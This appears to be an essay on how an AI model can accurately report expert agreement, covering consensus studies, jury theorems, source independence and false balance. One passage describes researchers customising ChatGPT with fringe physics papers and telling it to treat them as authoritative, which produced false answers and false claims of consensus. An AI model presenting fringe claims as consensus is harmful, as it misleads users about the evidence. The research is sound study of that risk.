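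Cook and colleagues argue that many abstracts on climate change take no position on its cause because scientists rarely restate what everyone in their field accepts, just as an astronomer does not begin a paper by confirming that the Earth orbits the Sun. To test this, they asked scientists to rate their own papers in full. By these ratings, 35.5% of the papers took no position, and more than half of those whose abstracts had seemed to take none endorsed human causation. Among the papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed it. This is good support for the argument, although only 14% of the scientists replied, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

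The method's biggest weakness is that the rules for classifying papers can greatly change the result. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, had earlier examined 928 papers from 1993 to 2003 and concluded that 75% endorsed the consensus. Cook and colleagues looked at nearly the same papers and put the figure at 28%. Oreskes had assumed that a paper about the effects of climate change, or about ways to limit it, implicitly accepts that humans are the cause, while Cook's team used stricter rules and classified most such papers as neutral. Neither found any paper that rejected the consensus. An assistant that cited only the 75% figure would give its user a very different impression of the literature than one that cited only the 28% figure.

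The 97.1% figure also calls for care because the raters were volunteers for Skeptical Science, a website that defends mainstream climate science, and accepted the consensus themselves. They first disagreed on 33% of the endorsement ratings. After comparing their reasons, they still disagreed on 16%, and a third person decided those. Ratings by the scientists who wrote the papers suggest that the raters missed endorsements more often than they saw ones that weren't there. "Endorsement" also included abstracts that said humans contribute to warming without saying how much, so the 97.1% is not the share that attributed most of the warming to humans.

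For an assessment report, a group of experts reviews the literature and agrees on a written judgement. This can include how likely a claim is to be true, which polls and counts of papers don't show directly. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded that most of the warming since the mid-20th century was "very likely" due to the increase in greenhouse gases from human activity. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%.

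When the authors agree on a single sentence for a report, readers cannot tell whether all of them were content with it or a third wanted something stronger. The need to agree may also favour cautious wording. Cook and colleagues mention the argument that scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama", which would make a report milder than its authors' private views. Reports also take years to write, so the latest one may predate important findings.

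A recent assessment report, if one exists, is usually the best place for an assistant to start, because its authors have weighed the evidence as well as one another's opinions. A survey or panel vote can then show how much disagreement the agreed text leaves out.

### Why 97% agreement is not a 97% chance of being right

The share of experts who accept a claim is different from the probability that the claim is true. Suppose 100 experts each think a new drug has a 60% chance of working. If a poll asks them whether it works, all 100 might answer yes, even though each of them thinks there is a 40% chance that it doesn't.

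In the climate literature, it is easy to confuse the level of support for a claim with the probability stated in the claim. Cook and colleagues measured how many abstracts supported the view that human activity is "very likely" causing most of the current warming, and found 97.1% support. "Very likely" is part of the view being supported, so support could have risen to 100% without changing that probability.

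For the same reason, 3% dissent does not mean a 3% chance that the majority is wrong. The dissenters may have noticed a real error, or they may have stopped following the research twenty years ago. Turning a vote into a probability requires knowing how often similar majorities in the same field have been right, and hardly any field keeps such a record. The Chicago panel partly avoids the confusion by asking its members both whether they agree and how confident they are.

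### Why search results are not a sample

An assistant that has no survey cannot reliably estimate opinion from its search results. Suppose that 200 experts have written on a question, that each independently holds view X with probability *p*, and that the search finds a supporter of X whenever one exists. All 200 reject X with probability (1 − *p*)^200, so the search finds a supporter with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^200.

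| Probability *p* that an expert holds X | Chance that the search finds a supporter | Chance that one expert drawn at random is a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 87% | 1% |
| 3% | 99.8% | 3% |
| 60% | almost 100% | 60% |

Someone who searches for an expert who holds a view and finds one has learned almost nothing about whether 3% or 60% of experts hold it, because the search would have succeeded either way. An expert chosen at random is much more informative. That expert is 20 times as likely to hold the view if the share is 60% as if it is 3%, so if the two figures seemed equally likely beforehand, finding that the expert holds it would raise the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 95%.

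Searching for both sides of a question doesn't show how widely each view is held. In a field of 200 experts, an assistant that looks for a supporter and an opponent of X will almost certainly find both, whether about 120 of the experts hold X or only six do. In either case, it can truthfully write "experts disagree."

A failed search can be more informative than a successful one. In this example, finding no supporter would favour a *p* of 0.1% over 3% by about 360 to 1. Real searches miss people, so an assistant that finds nobody has much weaker evidence than that. A successful search is more informative when the field is small. With only ten experts and a *p* of 3%, the search would succeed 26% of the time, so finding a supporter would favour 60% over 3% by nearly 4 to 1.

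To estimate *p*, the assistant needs a list of experts compiled without regard to their views on X, such as the contributors to a handbook or the staff of several university departments. If it checked 20 people chosen at random from the list and none held X, it could be fairly confident that *p* was below about 14%, since a higher figure would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Most questions don't justify that many searches, and many of the 20 may never have written about X. But even a rough attempt would be more useful to the user than finding another supporter of X.

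### Ten pages, one origin

Many search results may also repeat the same source, which makes them a poor guide to how widely a view is held. Harvey and colleagues found that more than 80% of the climate change denial blogs they studied relied on one person's claims about polar bears, as Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) report in *The Illusion of Consensus*. That person had done no relevant research.

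Statisticians have a formula for discounting such repetition. If *n* sources all have the same correlation *r* with one another, they count as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average, a measure of its random error. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance by *n*, but errors the estimates share don't cancel out, so the variance falls by less. Ten pages with a correlation of 0.8 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent pages.

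More pages of the same kind would hardly help. A thousand would count as about 1.25 independent pages, which is the limit for any number of pages. With a correlation of 0.1, ten pages would count as more than five. These figures are only illustrations, because an assistant can't calculate the correlation from the pages themselves. It can, however, look for signs of a common origin, such as the same quotation or the same named expert on every page.

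Repetition matters less if the aim is only to count how many people hold a view. If ten bloggers hold the same view about polar bears because they trust the same man, all ten still belong in a count of what bloggers think, though that count doesn't show what zoologists think.

Readers often overlook whether several articles rely on the same source. In their first experiment, Yousif and colleagues gave 240 American adults invented news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same set, but with all four optimistic articles citing one expert. A third group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic article. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

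Citing four separate experts raised agreement by 15 points compared with the third group, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. The two-point difference could easily have been due to chance. Most readers could pick out the experts' names from a list afterwards, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition.

One could defend these readers by arguing that an expert whom four journalists independently choose may be especially good. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the journalists with students who were writing essays about a Swedish tax proposal and had no expertise to guide their choice of source. The results were similar, with increases of 12 points for separate sources and 11 for a repeated one. This weakens the defence but doesn't rule it out, because a reader could still suppose that the students had picked the most persuasive source.

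In another experiment, readers had to identify the sources before giving their ratings. Repeating one expert's opinion still raised agreement by 11 points, compared with 14 points for opinions from separate experts. When the researchers excluded the most extreme ratings, the gap became clear enough to suggest that readers slightly discounted the repetition. Drawing attention to the sources may therefore help only a little.

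The researchers also asked people directly whether articles were more believable when they cited different sources or when they all cited the same one. Half chose different sources, a third saw no difference and 16% preferred a single source. Even those who chose different sources went on to give the repeated expert considerable weight, with an increase of 14 points compared with 20 for separate experts. Yousif and colleagues treat the two increases as equal because the difference was not statistically significant. But each comparison involved only about 80 people, too few to rule out a real difference of that size. These readers may have discounted the repetition, but not enough.

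Readers were much better at telling independent reports from repeated ones when the question was whether a bear had been on a school campus. Reports from several students raised agreement by 23 points, while several articles quoting the same student raised it by only 4. A second article about the bear obviously adds nothing if its author did not see it. With an economic forecast, a reader may assume that each writer has checked the expert's reasoning, and may also wonder how independent four economists are if they all study the same statistics.

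Later research by Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues, described in Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"*, supports this last explanation. Readers gave more weight to separate sources than to a repeated one when the material made clear that the separate sources used independent data. An assistant could apply this by writing "all four articles rely on the same forecast" or "three teams used separate data", because the number of articles alone would probably mislead.

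### How a few quoted people become "the public"

Readers also judge a whole population by a few quoted individuals, whom communication researchers call exemplars. In an early experiment, Zillmann, Perkins and Sundar (1992) had people read a story stating that a third of those on a certain diet regained weight. Versions of the story differed in how many of the dieters they described had regained it. Readers' later estimates followed those examples more closely than the stated third, according to *What Vox Pops Say and How That Matters*.

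That paper also reports a much larger experiment on street interviews, or "vox pops". In January 2017, 2,175 people in Flanders watched a realistic television report about whether the government should invest in main roads or in cycle routes. The report showed four passers-by who all took the same side. Viewers then estimated what most Flemish people wanted, on a scale from 1 for cycle routes to 7 for roads. The average estimate was 4.04 among viewers who saw four supporters of cycle routes and 4.98 among those who saw four supporters of roads. The viewers' own preferences shifted in the same direction by about half a point.

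The form of the quotation also mattered. The gap between the two estimates was 1.17 points when the passers-by gave explicit opinions, such as that the government should invest in roads first, and 0.72 points when they only described experiences, such as falling off a bicycle because of a hole in the path. An assistant that looks for a quotable opinion therefore chooses the kind of material that shifts readers' estimates more.

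Some viewers heard the reporter call the interviews "non-representative". The warning did not measurably reduce the effect, even though about three-quarters of those who heard it in a separate check recalled it correctly. This is discouraging for disclaimers, but a clearer one might have worked better. The reporter also said that the team had approached "a few random Flemings", and many people take "random" to mean unbiased.

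In *'Vox Twitterati'*, Ross and Dumitrescu studied online news articles, which are closer to an assistant's written answer than television interviews are. They added five tweets to otherwise balanced articles, with four tweets taking one side and one taking the other. The first of their two experiments concerned a new road near Norwich, in eastern England, which only 2% of the participants had heard of. Readers who saw mostly favourable tweets estimated public support 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale than readers who saw no tweets. Mostly hostile tweets lowered the estimate by about half a point.

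The second experiment concerned plans to combine health and social care in England, which were in the news at the time. Favourable tweets raised the estimate by only a quarter of a point, but hostile ones lowered it by 0.9. Five strangers could change readers' impression of public opinion even on a prominent national issue. The tweets also seem to have affected some readers' own opinions, mostly by changing what they believed other people thought. This finding is less secure because it rests on a statistical model of how the two are connected.

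These experiments concern the general public, but an assistant more often quotes experts. The same thing could easily happen with expert opinions, because people are bad at allowing for how an example was chosen, a weakness known as selection neglect.

Numbers sometimes influence people more than examples do. In *The effect of popular exemplars and expert account base-rate information on perceived public opinion*, about 1,000 people watched an invented television report that contained either street interviews or an expert who described how opinion was divided. Both changed what viewers believed the public thought, but the expert's account changed it more. The researchers attribute this to the expert's presence on screen, which they say made the figures vivid and credible. Most earlier studies had found that examples had more influence than figures.

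Viewers' own opinions may follow a different pattern. In *Effects of popular exemplars in television news*, Lefevere, De Swert and Walgrave compared ordinary citizens, experts and politicians speaking on the same issue, and found that the citizens had the most influence on what viewers thought. An expert who cites figures may therefore be the better way to show viewers what the public thinks, even if an ordinary citizen with a complaint may do more to change their minds.

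## When expert agreement is evidence and when dissent should count

Telling a reader that 93% of a panel of economists agree with a claim is useful only if their agreement makes the claim more likely to be true. The argument for reporting such agreement runs as follows:

1. Most people who ask an assistant a question cannot weigh the evidence themselves.
2. People qualified in the subject judge it better than chance.
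3. When many of them reach the same answer with some independence, their agreement is stronger evidence than one opinion.
4. An assistant can report that agreement accurately.
5. So it should.

Few people can weigh the evidence on most questions. A patient choosing between two drugs has rarely read the trials and could not easily spot a flaw in them. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is sometimes rational to accept an authority's word uncritically. An assistant can help by explaining the evidence, but a patient who understands three trials still needs to know whether the other thirty had similar results.

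Whether experts beat chance depends on the question. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, the philosopher Boaz Miller describes a common argument that laypeople should trust scientists because science, despite its biases, is still the most reliable route to the truth. This supports trusting scientists in general, but they may still do badly on a particular question. For example, economists who measure last year's inflation accurately may be poor at forecasting next year's.

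### Condorcet's judges

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 how having more judges can add to the evidence. According to *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theorem concerns a group that decides between two options by majority vote. Suppose 101 judges each have a 60% chance of being right, and one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of 101. Adding this up for every *k* from 51 to 101 gives about a 98% chance that the majority is right.

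If independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three and 75% of the time in a group of eleven. Larger groups do better because individual errors tend to cancel out. In a group of 101, about 61 judges are right on average, so the majority is wrong only if an unusually large number err at once. Larger groups do worse, however, when their members are worse than chance. If each of the 101 judges were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

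The result also depends heavily on independence. In every row of this table, each judge is right 60% of the time overall.

| How the 101 judges reach their answers | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 98% |
| All rely on the same evidence, which misleads them on one question in ten | 90% |
| They form five blocs of about 20, and each bloc copies its own leader | 68% |
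| A hundred of them copy one judge | 60% |

The second row assumes that nobody copies anyone. Each judge is right 65% of the time when the shared evidence is sound, but only 15% of the time when it is misleading. The majority almost always errs in the misleading cases, so adding more judges could never raise its accuracy above 90%. Experts have difficulty avoiding this kind of dependence. In *Jury Theorems* (the paper, not the encyclopedia entry of the same title), Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Experts often become competent by studying the same data and textbooks, so they can share the same mistakes.

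The 98% figure is an average over every way the vote could go, so a reader who knows the actual vote can make a better estimate. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, each independent vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and opposing votes cancel out. A vote of 51 to 50 is therefore only as informative as one judge's opinion, and the majority has a 60% chance of being right. With a vote of 61 to 40, the chance is above 99.9%, though an assistant could truthfully write "most experts agree" in both cases.

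Real panels are often more united than this model predicts. Independent judges who were each right 60% of the time would almost never produce a 93% majority. When a panel does, its members must be much more accurate than that, or something else must have pushed them towards the same answer, and we can't tell which from the vote alone.

### Whether copied opinions count

Goldman's point that copied agreement adds no evidence comes from comparing probabilities. An expert's belief is evidence to the extent that the expert is more likely to hold it if it is true than if it is false. A follower's agreement is further evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the expert is right than when the expert is wrong. In Goldman's example, a guru's disciple agrees either way, so the disciple's agreement doesn't change the odds that the belief is true. The same is true if the disciple agrees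 only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs.

In Goldman's view, experts' agreement can be evidence even when they don't work in isolation. A scientist who hears a colleague's argument, looks for objections and finds good answers to them might have caught a mistake if there had been one, so that scientist's agreement adds some evidence.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of judging a view by how many experts hold it. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with the example of a weather forecast. If several sensible people accept whatever a meteorologist forecasts, they may be good judges of meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology themselves. Their trust is evidence that she is reliable, which makes her forecast more credible.

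Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, arguing that we don't need a special rule against counting dependent opinions. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates Lackey's argument with three students in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth the opposite, and Chad copies Beth. If Chad checked Beth's reasoning, or at least had grounds to think her reliable, his agreement adds some support. If he copied her blindly, he is a worse reasoner than the other two, and that is enough reason to ignore him.

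Barnett replies with a deliberately unrealistic case about telling the sex of chickens. One person judges by how a chicken moves its head, and millions of others judge by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the two methods disagree about a bird, the millions should count for no more than the one person. Yet nobody copied anyone, and everyone is equally rational, so Lackey's explanation for ignoring Chad does not apply. Barnett proposes asking whether a listener who knew one opinion could have predicted the other. If the listener could have predicted it with certainty, the second opinion adds nothing.

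This test also accounts for what is right in Coady's objection. Someone who has never heard of the meteorologist cannot predict that sensible people will trust her, so learning that they do is informative, but the thousandth follower adds little. An assistant should therefore give a scientific society's endorsement more weight when the society reviewed the evidence and could have disagreed than when it routinely repeats another body's statements.

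### What else could explain an agreement

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller asks when knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus. The three rival explanations are that the experts were right by luck, that something misled all of them, and that they agreed for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation, drafted by leading geneticists. They presented a consensus and hid major disagreements about which doses were safe, because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety and doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty. An assistant that summarised the report accurately would have told users that the experts agreed when they did not.

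Miller gives three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation.

The first is social calibration, meaning that the experts share standards of evidence, formal methods and basic assumptions, so that they are agreeing to the same thing. The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo produced a consensus document partly by leaving terms such as "family planning" open to interpretation. Physicists, by contrast, use the same mathematics even though they disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality. Miller concludes that their consensus covers the theory's empirical content but not any one interpretation of it.

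The second is apparent consilience of evidence, which means that several kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion and the experts are not ignoring or suppressing any that seems to support a different one. Miller requires only that the evidence appear to agree. Experts can reasonably differ about how to weigh a trial against an animal study, so there is no neutral way to prove that all the evidence really agrees.

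The third is social diversity. Experts with different employers, funders and backgrounds are less likely to share a hidden bias. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study. If tobacco companies turn out to have funded all the studies, their influence explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and none requires unanimity. Miller counts the view that HIV causes AIDS as a consensus, even though a few scientists deny it, because researchers and doctors build their work on it. The need for diversity is more controversial. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that more rigorous methods of assessing evidence could serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity can be a hindrance.

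An assistant could check a review article for the methods and funding of the studies it covers, though the review may not list them. Suppressed evidence is much harder to find because it may never have reached the web.

### Three reversals

The bacterial cause of stomach ulcers is the hardest case for signalling consensus. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. A 1954 study by Palmer, a prominent scientist, had seemed to refute the bacterial theory, and standard physiology suggested that no bacteria could survive in the stomach. Drug companies also had little reason to support a theory that would replace long-term acid treatment with a single course of antibiotics. Miller uses the case to show that several independent influences can push a profession towards the same mistake.

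In 1980, the label "doctors agree that acid causes ulcers, and almost none suspect bacteria" would have been accurate, but it would have misled a patient. It would have helped a little to add that acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers but that the ulcers usually came back after treatment stopped. The patient would then have known that the acid explanation was incomplete, though not that an infection was involved.

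In 1984 Barry Marshall swallowed the bacteria that he and Robin Warren suspected of causing ulcers, and his stomach became inflamed. This supported their theory but didn't show that the bacteria caused ulcers. By then the label for their theory should have been "a minority expert view with new evidence". Trials later showed that ulcers seldom returned once antibiotics had cleared the infection, and in 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. From then on, "expert consensus" would have been accurate, with the qualification that painkillers such as aspirin also cause many ulcers.

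In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once been joined, citing matching coastlines, fossils and rocks. Most geologists rejected the idea for decades, largely because nobody knew of a force that could move a continent. But a few specialists, including Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain, kept arguing for it. In 1930 an assistant could have accurately reported that most geologists rejected continental drift because it lacked a mechanism, while a minority accepted it because of the fossils and rocks.

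A reader would probably have sided with the majority, which was wrong about continental drift. But the reader would also have seen that the main objection was the lack of a mechanism, and that finding one could change the majority's view. The majority was right to reject the forces Wegener had suggested. In the 1950s and 1960s, magnetic measurements of rocks on land and on the sea floor provided strong new evidence, and by the early 1970s most geologists accepted that continents move. During that shift, a label's date mattered more than its wording, because a statement copied from a ten-year-old textbook would have been out of date.

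Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI assistant risked reporting a consensus on airborne spread that nobody had established. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on social media that the disease was not airborne. An accurate label that spring would have been "the WHO says that it is not airborne, but there is little direct evidence and some specialists disagree." "Experts agree" would have been wrong at the time, whatever later research found. In July, 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health authorities to take airborne spread seriously, and "experts are divided" was then a fair description. The WHO acknowledged airborne spread in stages over 2020 and 2021, and by the end of 2021 the label could have been "most specialists accept that it is airborne."

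Part of that dispute was about the word "airborne". Many doctors used it only for diseases such as measles, which can spread across a room and linger in the air. Specialists in aerosols, the fine particles that float in air, also used it for particles that people inhale at close range. This is a failure of social calibration, and an assistant could have avoided much of the confusion by explaining how the virus might travel instead of repeating "airborne".

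These cases are famous because the majority was wrong, so they can't show how often majorities are wrong. Miller remarks in his overview that for every Galileo there are hundreds of misguided contrarians, now forgotten. An assistant that treated every dissenter as a possible Marshall would mislead its users far more often than one that reported the consensus.

Dissent deserves more attention when it comes with evidence that other researchers can check and that the majority has not yet answered. Marshall had such evidence after 1984, as did du Toit and Holmes. The arguments of people who deny that HIV causes AIDS were answered decades ago. An assistant can look for unanswered evidence without knowing who will turn out to be right.

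The reversals don't refute the case for reporting expert agreement, because users wouldn't necessarily have more accurate beliefs without it. A patient in 1980 who had never heard the consensus on ulcers would have been no more likely to suspect bacteria. But the ulcer case is a good reason for assistants to present the consensus as what experts currently think, along with their evidence, rather than as settled fact.

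### Moral and political questions

Condorcet's theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer and that each judge does better than chance at finding it. Both assumptions are controversial in ethics. Philosophers who study ethics know the arguments well and may be quicker to notice an inconsistency. But outsiders can't check their moral judgments the way they can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. Philosophers' answers about the runaway trolley also changed with the order in which two questions were asked.

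*Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) presents Sarah McGrath's argument that controversial moral beliefs are not knowledge. A belief is controversial in McGrath's sense if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. If McGrath is right, neither side in philosophers' disagreement about eating meat knows that its view is correct. The argument doesn't apply to the belief that slavery is wrong, because hardly anyone now denies it. It would also apply outside morality, for example to equally well-informed economists who disagree about the minimum wage.

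Wide moral agreement can also have little to do with truth. Miller points out that leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about basic doctrine but all reject homosexuality, and he argues that their agreement gives the view no extra credibility. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker disputes Miller's broader claim that such accidental agreement is likely.

Most political questions combine facts and values. Whether a city should raise its minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs would disappear, which economists study, and partly on how to weigh higher pay for some workers against lost jobs for others. An assistant can report expert agreement on the factual part. It can explain the main positions on the value judgment and who holds them, without suggesting that the most popular position is correct because it is popular.

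### Who belongs to the expert group

Whoever defines the expert group can often determine the result. In the spring of 2020, separate polls of infection-control doctors and aerosol scientists might well have given different answers on COVID-19. Both groups had relevant expertise, the doctors in how infections spread in hospitals and the aerosol scientists in how particles move through air.

A purely formal definition of an expert community can let in too many people. The philosopher Helen Longino proposed that a community's agreement counts as knowledge if the community meets certain standards of open criticism, such as providing public venues for criticism and responding to it. Goldman objected that creationists with their own peer-reviewed journals might meet these standards. But excluding everyone who rejects the mainstream view would make it true by definition that the experts agree.

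An assistant can avoid much of this circularity by choosing its experts before looking at their answers, but that won't settle cases like COVID-19, where two qualified groups may disagree.

### Whether an assistant can recognise fringe science

Reporting agreement accurately is difficult for any automatic system. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman developed an algorithm that detects consensus from clusters of papers that cite one another, on the assumption that a citation is more likely to signal agreement than disagreement. Jeroen Bruggeman and colleagues argued that different clusters appear when positive and negative citations are separated, and separating them requires the human judgement that the algorithm was meant to avoid.

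Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that scientists learn what not to read by spending years among other specialists, which lets them dismiss fringe papers without examining each one. Language models lack this experience and rely on patterns in text. The researchers still expect models to give mainstream answers most of the time, because mainstream science dominates technical writing on the internet.

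The team chose two subjects in physics, gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant. Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time that detectors first picked up in 2015. The fine-structure constant is a number that describes the strength of electromagnetism, and physicists can measure it but not derive it from theory. For each subject, a physicist picked ten papers from viXra, a website for alternative views whose papers often look like ordinary science. The team uploaded the papers to a custom version of ChatGPT 5.1 and told it to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that led back to viXra.

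The physicists then put five questions about the constant and six about gravitational waves to the custom versions and to ordinary ChatGPT, and marked each answer out of ten for correctness. Ordinary ChatGPT's answers broadly matched the physicists' views and scored between 6 and 10 on every question, while the custom versions scored at or near zero. One question was whether the fine-structure constant can be expressed through the Madelung constant, a number used to describe crystals. Ordinary ChatGPT answered that there was no known relationship. The custom version answered yes and credited an exact formula to one of the viXra authors.

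The custom versions also produced false claims of consensus. According to one answer, the fine-structure constant was "consistently interpreted" "across the literature" as the result of a deeper physical law, but that literature was only the ten papers the team had uploaded. A reader who did not know this would have mistaken a fringe view for the majority position in physics.

The experiment shows how easily someone can build such an assistant. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and nobody had to retrain the model. It does not show that ordinary models fail to set fringe work aside, since the custom versions were instructed to trust it. A human research assistant with the same instructions might have written much the same answers. Ordinary ChatGPT's marks suggest that it does set fringe work aside, at least on these questions, most of which had well-established answers.

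Two informal tests add some support to the researchers' argument. In one, they asked several ordinary models to write up an imaginary discovery by LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole and a neutron star with ten times the mass of the Sun. Neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two models noticed the problem. None noticed that the black hole was too massive for LIGO to have detected the pair. The other test, on an unusual type of wave, produced mostly bland answers and some bizarre suggestions. The researchers acknowledge that both prompts took considerable expertise to write. The tests also concern technical understanding more than the ability to recognise a fringe paper.

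Eleven questions in two areas of physics are a small sample, and the co-authors who marked the answers had also chosen the questions and the fringe papers. The team argues that lay readers could not tell the answers apart, but did not test this. It reports that its own non-physicists could not have done so without help. ChatGPT 5.1 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better or worse.

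A more direct test would be to mix fringe and mainstream papers in an ordinary model's search results, give it no instructions about which to trust, and ask it what most physicists think. The hardest questions would probably be those that enthusiasts have written a lot about but specialists have not, because mainstream science would no longer dominate what the model reads.

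## False balance and what it does to a reader

False balance means giving two views similar space or standing when experts or the evidence heavily favour one. An assistant can mislead its reader this way even when it recognises that hardly any experts hold one of the views. Suppose an answer about the carbon tax spent one paragraph on the case for the tax and an equally long one on Lazear's objection. Every sentence could be true, and the reader would still think economists were split.

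An answer can mention Lazear without creating false balance. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, argue that the problem is how much weight the media give an unscientific view, not that they mention it. An answer that reported the vote of 93% to 2% and then gave Lazear's objection in a sentence would tell the reader what the objection was and how unusual it was. But a single sentence can also create false balance. "Economists disagree about whether a carbon tax is cheaper" gives both sides the same standing without describing either side's argument.

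Giving competing views similar space is fair when opinion is divided, as it was on the minimum wage. Scientists have also disagreed about how to explain high-temperature superconductivity. According to *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, one type of explanation, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, dominated the early research and then lost ground to several competitors. The researchers had trouble reaching complete consensus even among themselves. An answer that gave only the most popular explanation would hide an ongoing dispute.

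*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists both errors as manipulative techniques. It describes false balance as presenting a consensus view and a fringe view as equally valid, and false consensus as presenting a partisan view as universally accepted without evidence that it is. The custom versions of ChatGPT that Collins and colleagues built on fringe physics produced false consensus.

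On questions of value there may be no expert majority to misrepresent, so it is usually fair to set out the main positions at similar length. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how people rate AI answers, starts from this approach and usually considers two sides. It points out that someone must decide which positions count as a side, because covering every position would make an answer overwhelmingly long. Wikipedia's editors face the same problem when they decide which views to exclude as fringe. The problem is harder for an assistant, which has to answer whatever people ask.

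### Balance in newspapers and at the BBC

A reporter who gives both parties in a political dispute the same attention is hard to accuse of taking sides. In science reporting, balance can also replace checking, since few journalists have the time or expertise to test a scientist's claims. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, counted how often American newspapers balanced their climate change coverage this way.

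For "Balance as Bias" (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff searched four major papers, including the New York Times and the Washington Post, for news stories about "global warming" from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 and took a random sample of 636, of which 340 dealt with whether humans contribute to warming.

| Treatment of the human contribution to warming | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 179 | 53% |
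| Both views, with the emphasis on the human contribution | 120 | 35% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on doubts about it | 21 | 6% |
| Only the human contribution | 20 | 6% |

Boykoff and Boykoff object to the 53% of articles that gave both views roughly equal attention. One of their examples is a 1995 Washington Post story that quoted a forecaster who expected the greenhouse theory to be remembered as "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century". They don't object to every article that mentioned a sceptic. In their view, the articles that presented both views but stressed the human contribution matched the science most closely.

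In 1988 and 1989, most articles stressed the human contribution to global warming. Balanced accounts became dominant from 1990, even though the IPCC's reports were becoming more confident. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to the growing politicisation of the subject and to a small group of sceptics who became influential in the news.

The count may understate how fair some of the early articles were, because it measured all of them against the scientific consensus as the IPCC described it. Steve Jones, a geneticist who later reviewed the BBC's science coverage, thought that around 1990 there was still a genuine scientific debate about whether climate change was real. That debate is a much weaker excuse for articles written in 2002.

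Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 articles on what to do about warming and found that 78% gave roughly equal attention to urgent, compulsory measures and to cautious, voluntary ones. They consider this biased too, arguing that scientists agreed that immediate and mandatory action was needed. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepts their finding about the science, objects that they confuse scientific findings with what ought to be done. This is a good objection. Climate scientists can estimate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but how much to spend on preventing that warming is partly a question of values, so the newspapers' balance on that question may have been fair.

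The BBC Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, commissioned Jones's assessment and published it in its *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011). Jones thought the coverage was very good overall but that journalists sometimes applied the impartiality rules too rigidly. He caricatured the result as a report in which a mathematician discovers that 2 + 2 = 4, a spokesperson for a fringe group insists that it is 5, and the presenter concludes that it is something like 4.5 but the debate goes on. He worked largely from interviews and examples, so his assessment doesn't show how common such reports were.

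One of Jones's main examples was the claim that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, causes autism. The BBC and other outlets kept giving campaigners exposure long after experts had settled the question. Jones cites a survey in which most people, at the height of the scare, thought that equal time for both sides must mean equal evidence. The Open University's *MMR and the media* puts the figure at 39%, so "most" may be too strong. The survey also can't show how much balanced coverage contributed to the scare. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that the scare gained momentum only in 2001, three years after the paper that prompted it, and partly because Tony Blair, then prime minister, would not say whether his son had received the vaccine.

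Jones also criticised a radio item on genetically modified potatoes. A Friends of the Earth campaigner got more time than the scientist and made several claims that Jones considered wrong. One was that the potatoes would contaminate other varieties, although farmers grow almost all commercial potatoes from tubers, not seeds. Jones thought the BBC could have had a sensible discussion about genes crossing between species, which worries some scientists, or about whether the crops help or harm poor farmers, on which economists disagree.

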